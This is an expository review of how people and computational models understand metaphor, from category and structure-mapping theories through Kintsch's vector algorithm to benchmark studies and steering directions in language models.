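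Andrew Ortony proposed counting only the shared properties that are much more prominent in the second thing than in the first. Covering is prominent in veils but not in dew, and silence is prominent in neither. This solves both problems, but Bowdle and Gentner point out two more. First, in "men are wolves", men prey on others socially while wolves eat their prey, so strictly speaking they do not share the property. Second, "the mind is a computer" gave psychologists new ideas about minds, such as that thinking proceeds in stages. Matching the known features of minds and computers could not supply such an idea, because it was not yet among the known features of minds.

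Likeness can still help, though. Bowdle and Gentner cite studies in which people found metaphors more apt, and understood them faster, when the two things being compared were more alike.

Glucksberg and Boaz Keysar proposed in 1990 that people understand metaphors as statements about category membership, not as comparisons. On their account, "jail" in "my job is a jail" names both a building for criminals and the wider category of unpleasant, confining situations, of which a real jail is a typical member. The speaker puts the job into the wider category. This explains why the sentence does not work in reverse, since a category does not belong to its members. It also explains how a metaphor can be informative, because the job takes on everything that is true of the category.

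A hearer cannot tell which category a metaphor uses from the second noun alone. "A child is a snowflake" means that each child is unique, but "youth is a snowflake" means that youth does not last. Glucksberg and his colleagues later revised the theory so that the second noun suggests several categories and the first noun narrows them down. Bowdle and Gentner think this demands too much of the hearer, who would have to keep in mind many categories, such as things that are unique, short-lived, delicate, white or wintry, and then suppress all but one.

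In *Metaphor is like analogy*, Gentner, Bowdle and colleagues (2001) treat metaphor as a kind of analogy that people interpret by structure mapping. In "men are wolves", the men correspond to the wolves and their victims to the prey. The relation between hunter and hunted matches, even though physical features such as teeth and fur do not.

This account also gives categories a role, in what Bowdle and Gentner call the *career of metaphor*. People understand a new metaphor by comparison, and come to understand it as a category as it becomes familiar. *Metaphor Comprehension* gives the example "science is a glacier". "Glacier" has no established sense of "anything that progresses slowly but steadily", so a reader has to align science with a real glacier. If enough writers used the word this way, the category would form as a by-product, and later readers could retrieve it from memory.

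Bowdle and Gentner used grammar to test for a shift from comparison to categorisation. "X is like Y" has the form of a comparison, and "X is Y" has the form of a categorisation. In three experiments, they found that people's choice between the two forms reflected this shift. In later experiments, other psychologists found that some new figures work better as metaphors than as similes, which the theory does not predict.

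The distinction between familiar and new metaphors matters for judging computer models, because a model may only be reproducing a familiar one. Momen and colleagues contrast "attack an argument", which uses a sense of "attack" found in dictionaries, with "the arrested water", which does not use a dictionary sense of "arrest".

### Filtering the neighbours of "shark"

Kintsch's algorithm resembles the revised category theory, except that a computer has no trouble with hundreds of candidates. Psychologists call the lawyer the *topic* of the metaphor and the shark its *vehicle*. The algorithm filters the vehicle's neighbours by their closeness to the topic:

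1. Find the 500 words with the highest cosine to "shark".
2. Of these, take the five with the highest cosine to "lawyer".
3. Drop any word whose cosine with either noun is below 0.14, which is two standard deviations above the average for the whole vocabulary.
4. Average the vectors of "lawyer", "shark" and the remaining words t₁ to t₅:

v = (lawyer + shark + t₁ + … + t₅) / 7

The five words had an average cosine of 0.30 with "shark" and 0.20 with "lawyer". To interpret the resulting vector, Kintsch compared it with words he had chosen as landmarks. The vector was as close to the lawyer landmarks as "lawyer" itself was, but it had moved mainly towards "viciousness" and become slightly "fishy". A plain average of "lawyer" and "shark" did much worse. Its cosine was 0.83 with "shark" and 0.58 with "fish", so it described something halfway between a lawyer and a sea creature.

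The algorithm also distinguishes "my lawyer is a shark" from "my shark is a lawyer", because it starts from the neighbours of "lawyer" in the second sentence. A plain average gives the same result for both sentences.

The result depends heavily on the number of neighbours. Among the 100 words closest to "shark", none passed the threshold for "lawyer", so the metaphor left the meaning of "lawyer" unchanged. With 1,500 neighbours, too many fish words passed. For the literal sentence "my lawyer is young", 50 neighbours were enough. Kintsch deliberately used the same procedure for both kinds of sentence, because experiments had shown that people can understand a metaphor without first trying and rejecting a literal reading.

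Closeness can help in interpreting metaphor, though closeness to one noun alone misleads. Kintsch's algorithm uses only cosines and still finds that the lawyer is vicious. But it needs words that are at least weakly related to both nouns, and it finds a property of the lawyer rather than a set of correspondences, such as one between the lawyer's opponents and the shark's prey. Kintsch acknowledges that the vectors do not record how "shark" relates to its neighbours, for example that sharks have fins but endanger divers.

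Many metaphors are also less extreme than this one. Kintsch checked 12 that other psychologists had used in an experiment, and in ten the cosine between topic and vehicle was between 0.07 and 0.19 (0.15 for "rumors were plagues"). He suggests that such sentences lie between true metaphors and literal statements. On a test made of them, a program would earn credit for measuring closeness.

### Analogies between distant domains

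*Scientific and Creative Analogies in Pretrained Language Models* (Czinczoll, Yannakoudakis and colleagues, 2022) introduced SCAN, a larger test of correspondences between unlike domains. Its 65 mappings produce 449 questions. Twenty of the mappings come from Turney's Latent Relation Mapping Engine, and most of the rest from lists of metaphors that linguists had compiled. Three metaphor experts worked out the correspondences for the new metaphors. For example, in the mapping from argument to war, a debater corresponds to a combatant, a topic to a battleground and criticising to attacking. RelBERT later chose the right pair for about a quarter of SCAN's metaphors.

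The researchers turned each question into a sentence such as "If argument is like war, then debater is like", and the model had to supply the last word. A right answer in r-th place among the model's ten most probable words scored 1/r, and any other result scored 0. These are the average scores, with those on BATS for comparison:

| Model | BATS | SCAN, science | SCAN, metaphor |
|---|---|---|---|
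| GloVe with the parallelogram rule | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.006 |
| GPT-2 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.054 |
| BERT | 0.207 | 0.092 | 0.034 |
| BERT after training on BATS | 0.592 | 0.061 | 0.010 |

GloVe did as well as GPT-2 on BATS but almost completely failed on metaphors. Training on BATS nearly tripled BERT's score on BATS word pairs it had not trained on, but cut its score on metaphors by more than two thirds. GPT-2 and a multilingual version of BERT showed the same pattern. The models therefore learned how to answer questions about the 40 relations in BATS, and this did not carry over to finding a new relation.

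These models are now old, and their low scores are partly due to the open format, since a model that answers "fighter" instead of "combatant" gets no credit. In *Can language models learn analogical reasoning?*, Petersen and van der Plas avoided this problem by having models judge whether SCAN analogies were true or false. A baseline that used fastText vectors accepted 1% of the true metaphorical analogies and rejected all the false ones. BERT without further training accepted 88% of the true ones but rejected only 16% of the false ones. Both were right about half the time, as guessing would be.

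### Drawing conclusions from figurative sentences

In a follow-up to the sense-extension experiment, Yu tested whether the same training helps models understand figurative sentences. Yu trained BERT, GPT2-XL and LLaMA-7B on the sense-extension data, each with either the analogical or the associative objective, and then trained and tested them on two collections of inference questions.

IMPLI has 25,860 pairs of sentences, each with a metaphor or an idiom in the first sentence, and the model decides whether the second follows from it. "Time to come out from under a cloud and enjoy yourself" does not imply coming out from under a roof, although the two sentences differ by one word. Fig-QA has 10,256 questions built around pairs of similar figures with opposite meanings, such as a computer that is a race car and a computer that is a turtle. The model picks the literal sentence that matches.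 The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | Training on senses | IMPLI metaphors | IMPLI idioms | IMPLI all | Fig-QA all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | none | 80.15 | 69.72 | 71.18 | 86.05 |
| | associative | 78.60 | 72.33 | 73.29 | 85.51 |
| | analogical | 85.04 | 74.98 | 76.52 | 87.84 |
| GPT2-XL | none | 77.56 | 61.45 | 61.99 | 73.90 |
| | associative | 77.31 | 64.72 | 65.05 | 73.82 |
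| | analogical | 79.96 | 66.20 | 68.48 | 77.03 |
| LLaMA-7B | none | 87.85 | 84.93 | 85.21 | 89.10 |
| | associative | 88.95 | 80.01 | 80.97 | 83.39 |
| | analogical | 91.62 | 87.90 | 88.11 | 89.74 |

Analogical training produced the best score in every column for every model. Associative training, which pulls a word's senses together, helped BERT and GPT2-XL with idioms but lowered LLaMA's overall IMPLI score from 85.21 to 80.97. That drop came entirely from idioms, and LLaMA's score on metaphors rose slightly. Yu suspects that associative training pushes the different uses of a word so close together that the model loses distinctions it needs to understand the sentence.

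Training on patterns of sense extension helps with idioms, which is surprising because idioms are often treated as fixed phrases that a speaker has to memorise. Yu's explanation is that many idioms follow such patterns too. For example, "storm" in "weather the storm" extends from a natural event to a bad state of mind. Before analogical training, BERT gave a probability of 0.76 that weathering the storm implies calming it; afterwards, it gave 0.30.

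Gains on Fig-QA were smaller, with 1.8 points for BERT, 3.1 for GPT2-XL and 0.6 for LLaMA. They came mostly from visual metaphors, where BERT's score rose from 89.49 to 96.24. On questions that need social understanding, all three models did slightly worse after analogical training. Irony remained unsolved. For example, LLaMA interpreted "the place was as joyful as a funeral" as meaning that the place was joyful, with a probability of 0.57 before training and 0.55 after. An offset that represents a shared step between domains has no obvious way to reverse a meaning.

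The size of these gains is uncertain. Yu reports the spread over five runs for the sense-extension task but not for IMPLI and Fig-QA, so LLaMA's 0.6-point gain could be chance. The overall IMPLI scores also seem to contain an error. GPT2-XL gained 2.4 points on metaphors and 4.8 on idioms but 6.5 overall, which is impossible if the overall score combines the same two groups of questions. The separate scores for metaphors and idioms are probably more reliable.

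### Word overlap and fixed associations

A model can also get inference questions right for reasons unrelated to metaphor. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025), in *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, tested seven open models on five collections, including IMPLI and Fig-QA. They then used another model, Command R+, to rewrite the metaphorical sentences in literal language and ran the tests again. If metaphor makes the questions hard, the literal versions should be easier.

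For the best model, Qwen2.5-72B, the literal versions were harder in all five collections. To see whether the wording explained this, the researchers measured *edit distance*, the number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn the first sentence into the second. A small distance means the sentences overlap heavily.

| Collection | Accuracy, metaphorical | Accuracy, literal | Edit distance, metaphorical | Edit distance, literal |
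|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative-NLI | 95.4% | 88.6% | 6 | 24 |
| IMPLI | 95.0% | 87.6% | 12 | 35 |
| Meta4XNLI | 90.5% | 88.6% | 101 | 108 |
| FLUTE | 87.5% | 86.7% | 24 | 37 |
| Fig-QA | 85.2% | 80.6% | 27 | 36 |

Accuracy was highest in the two collections with the smallest distances, and it fell most where rewriting increased the distance most. The literal sentences were also longer, by less than about one word on average. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri conclude that overlap and sentence length influence the models more than metaphor does.

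Overlap in wording makes a question easier. For example, FLUTE pairs "Came the Spring with all its blunder" with "Came the Spring with all its splendor", so the model only has to compare "blunder" with "splendor". After the second sentence was rewritten to describe a season arriving with its full beauty, the model wrongly decided that it followed from the first.

The evidence does not fully support this conclusion, though. Meta4XNLI is the only one of the five collections whose sentences people wrote naturally, without swapping words, and it has by far the longest sentences and the largest distances. Yet Qwen did better on it than on FLUTE or Fig-QA. Edit distance also grows with sentence length, so the two measures are not independent. Some of the rewritten questions were also faulty. Command R+ turned "her mind is a steel trap" into a sentence about a mind that is "very sharp", which is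 another metaphor. It changed a fashion house's "muse" into a model who worked there, which made the expected answer wrong.

On Fig-QA, by contrast, all four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters did better on the literal versions than on the figurative ones. Gemma-3-4B, for example, scored 78.2% on the literal versions and 70.9% on the figurative ones. The paired sentences in Fig-QA start with the same words and differ only in the figure of speech, so word overlap gives little help. Metaphor seems to be an obstacle there, at least for small models.

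The two sentences in each IMPLI pair differ very little, so high accuracy on it is weak evidence of understanding metaphor. But this overlap cannot by itself explain why analogical training raised the scores in Yu's results, because the questions were the same before and after. The training may have made the models better at judging how changing a single word affects a sentence, which would help more on IMPLI than on Fig-QA, as Yu's results show for BERT and LLaMA.

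Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Alignment, Lexical Invariance, and Syntactic Influence in LLM Metaphor Processing*, tested another shortcut, in which a model relies on a word's fixed associations regardless of the sentence. They gave seven models a metaphorical word in its sentence, such as "appealed" in "The council appealed by case stated", and asked for 20 literal substitutes, then asked for 20 substitutes for the word on its own. If the two lists shared a word, the pair scored 100. Otherwise, the score was the highest GloVe cosine similarity between a word in one list and a word in the other, times 100.

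The averages ranged from 73 to 82. For DeepSeek-R1, more than half of the relatively novel metaphors still scored 100. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that associations often stay the same with or without context, which may help with familiar metaphors and mislead with new ones. They also warn that a high score does not prove a model ignores the sentence. The warning is justified because two lists of 20 can easily share one word, and people would probably offer "petitioned" both times too.

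Individual errors are clearer evidence that models rely on association. Fig-QA contains the sentence "The monks had the honor of a lawyer", which means that the monks were not honourable. One model explained it as having "the privilege of legal representation". It used an idea closely associated with "lawyer" and missed the comparison.

Ye and colleagues also found that several models detected more metaphors when the researchers broke the grammar by replacing the metaphorical word with a related word of the wrong part of speech, as in "The council complainant by case stated". The share of sentences labeled metaphorical rose from 29% to 46% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 35% to 44% for GPT-4. Every sentence in this collection contains a metaphor, so a model that labels odd-looking sentences as metaphorical will appear to improve.

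### Detecting metaphors in verbs left out of training

Detecting a metaphor is a separate task from interpreting it. A program can recognise that "absorbed" is metaphorical in "The committee absorbed the cost" without identifying its meaning. Kurtyigit, Schulte im Walde and Fraser (2026) asked in *Learning the Cue or Learning the Word?* whether detectors learn something general or just learn which verbs are usually metaphorical, as in the lexical memorisation of word pairs.

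They trained a RoBERTa-based detector on about 15,000 verb uses from a standard corpus, after removing every use of 30 chosen verbs, including "break", "hold" and "rise". They tested it on 600 sentences with these held-out verbs and on 300 new sentences with 30 other verbs that remained in the training data. Each set was about half metaphorical and half literal.

They also tested two reduced versions. One saw the sentence with the verb hidden behind a blank, and the other saw only the verb's static vector. The table gives F-scores, and the accuracy that follows from the published precision and recall:

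| What the detector sees | F-score, verbs in training | F-score, held-out verbs | Accuracy, verbs in training | Accuracy, held-out verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 0.817 | 0.672 | 83% | 72% |
| Sentence without the verb | 0.746 | 0.681 | 75% | 70% |
| Verb alone | 0.689 | 0.551 | 63% | 54% |

For verbs held out of training, hiding the verb made almost no difference to the detector's results. The verb alone was nearly useless, though it had some value if it had appeared in training. Kurtyigit and colleagues conclude that the detector recognises general signals in the context, and that knowledge of particular verbs improves its results further. The word "cost" after a hidden verb is one such signal, because many verbs that take a physical object are metaphorical when they take a sum of money.

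Accuracy is a useful check on the F-scores. A program that called every sentence metaphorical would have an F-score of 0.667 on the held-out set, almost the same as the detector's 0.672, but its accuracy would be only 50%. The detector's accuracy is higher than that, so it did learn something that applies to verbs outside its training, but it gets more than a quarter of the sentences wrong.

Hiding the verb may also not remove its influence completely, because RoBERTa can often predict the missing word, and that prediction may affect the result. The held-out verbs also weren't new to RoBERTa, since they had appeared many times in its pretraining data. Kurtyigit and colleagues found no significant correlation (−0.13) between how common a verb was and how well RoBERTa did on it, but with 30 verbs they could have detected only a fairly strong correlation.

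This experiment does not support the idea that detectors carry a relation from one verb to another. A detector that worked out how "hold" in a new sentence departs from its usual meaning should do worse when "hold" is hidden. The signal in the context may reflect a pattern shared by many verbs, but the detector needs only the noun to use it. Someone who hears "steal information" for the first time also needs the verb to know that the information was not given freely.

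### A general direction for metaphor

The most recent of these studies, *The Geometry of Metaphor* (Li, Andersen and Lewis, 2026), finds something similar inside language models. It tested eight open models from 2023 and 2024 on short sentences such as "the book is a puzzle" and "the welcome is warm". After a few examples, the models told metaphorical from literal sentences with 65% to 93% accuracy. They also judged whether a paraphrase was apt, such as "the politician is transparent" for "the politician is glass", with 70% to 86% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers left a set of verb sentences out of the rest of the study because the models did too badly on them.

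They then looked for a direction in the models' hidden states that separates the two kinds of sentence. The method is close to the averaged offset. They took the mean hidden state μ for metaphorical sentences and for literal ones, measured at the full stop, and added the difference to the hidden state h of a new sentence:

h + α(μ(metaphorical) − μ(literal))

Moving a model's hidden state in the appropriate direction corrected 54% to 88% of its wrong sentence labels, depending on the model. The factor α sets the strength of this change.

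The direction is partly general. In Llama 3.1 8B, a direction learned from adjectives also affected sentences with nouns, though less than one learned from nouns. The researchers also trained a more elaborate version, which changes only a small part of the hidden state, on adjectives from eight areas such as temperature, taste and depth. Training on all eight together worked better than training on each separately. In Llama, the version trained on all eight changed the answer for 91% of the depth sentences, compared with 34% for the version trained on depth alone. More training data explains part of this advantage, but when both versions had equal amounts in Gemma 2 9B, the general version was still at least as good in six of the eight areas.

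Directions of this kind can also change what a model writes. Llama explained "icy" in "icy pavement" as "extremely cold and slippery", but with such a direction applied at α = 5, it wrote "extremely cold and unfriendly". Across the models, the mean difference turned literal explanations into metaphorical ones in 26% to 52% of cases, and metaphorical explanations into literal ones in only 3% to 28%. Another language model judged the results and agreed with a human judge on 79 of 100 examples.

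The pavement example also shows a limit of the direction. The change made the model switch to "unfriendly", the established figurative sense of "icy", which it had already learned. The model did not adapt that sense to the noun, and "unfriendly" makes no sense for a pavement. In Kintsch's algorithm, by contrast, the topic determines which features of the vehicle are kept.

Newer models have also been weak on metaphors in videos. In *MetaphorVU* (2026), GPT-5 scored 63.7 and Gemini 3 Pro 63.8, while people scored 83.4 on a sample of 100 videos. Both models have since been replaced. The gap may come partly from mistakes in seeing what happens in a video, which don't arise with written metaphors such as "my lawyer is a shark."
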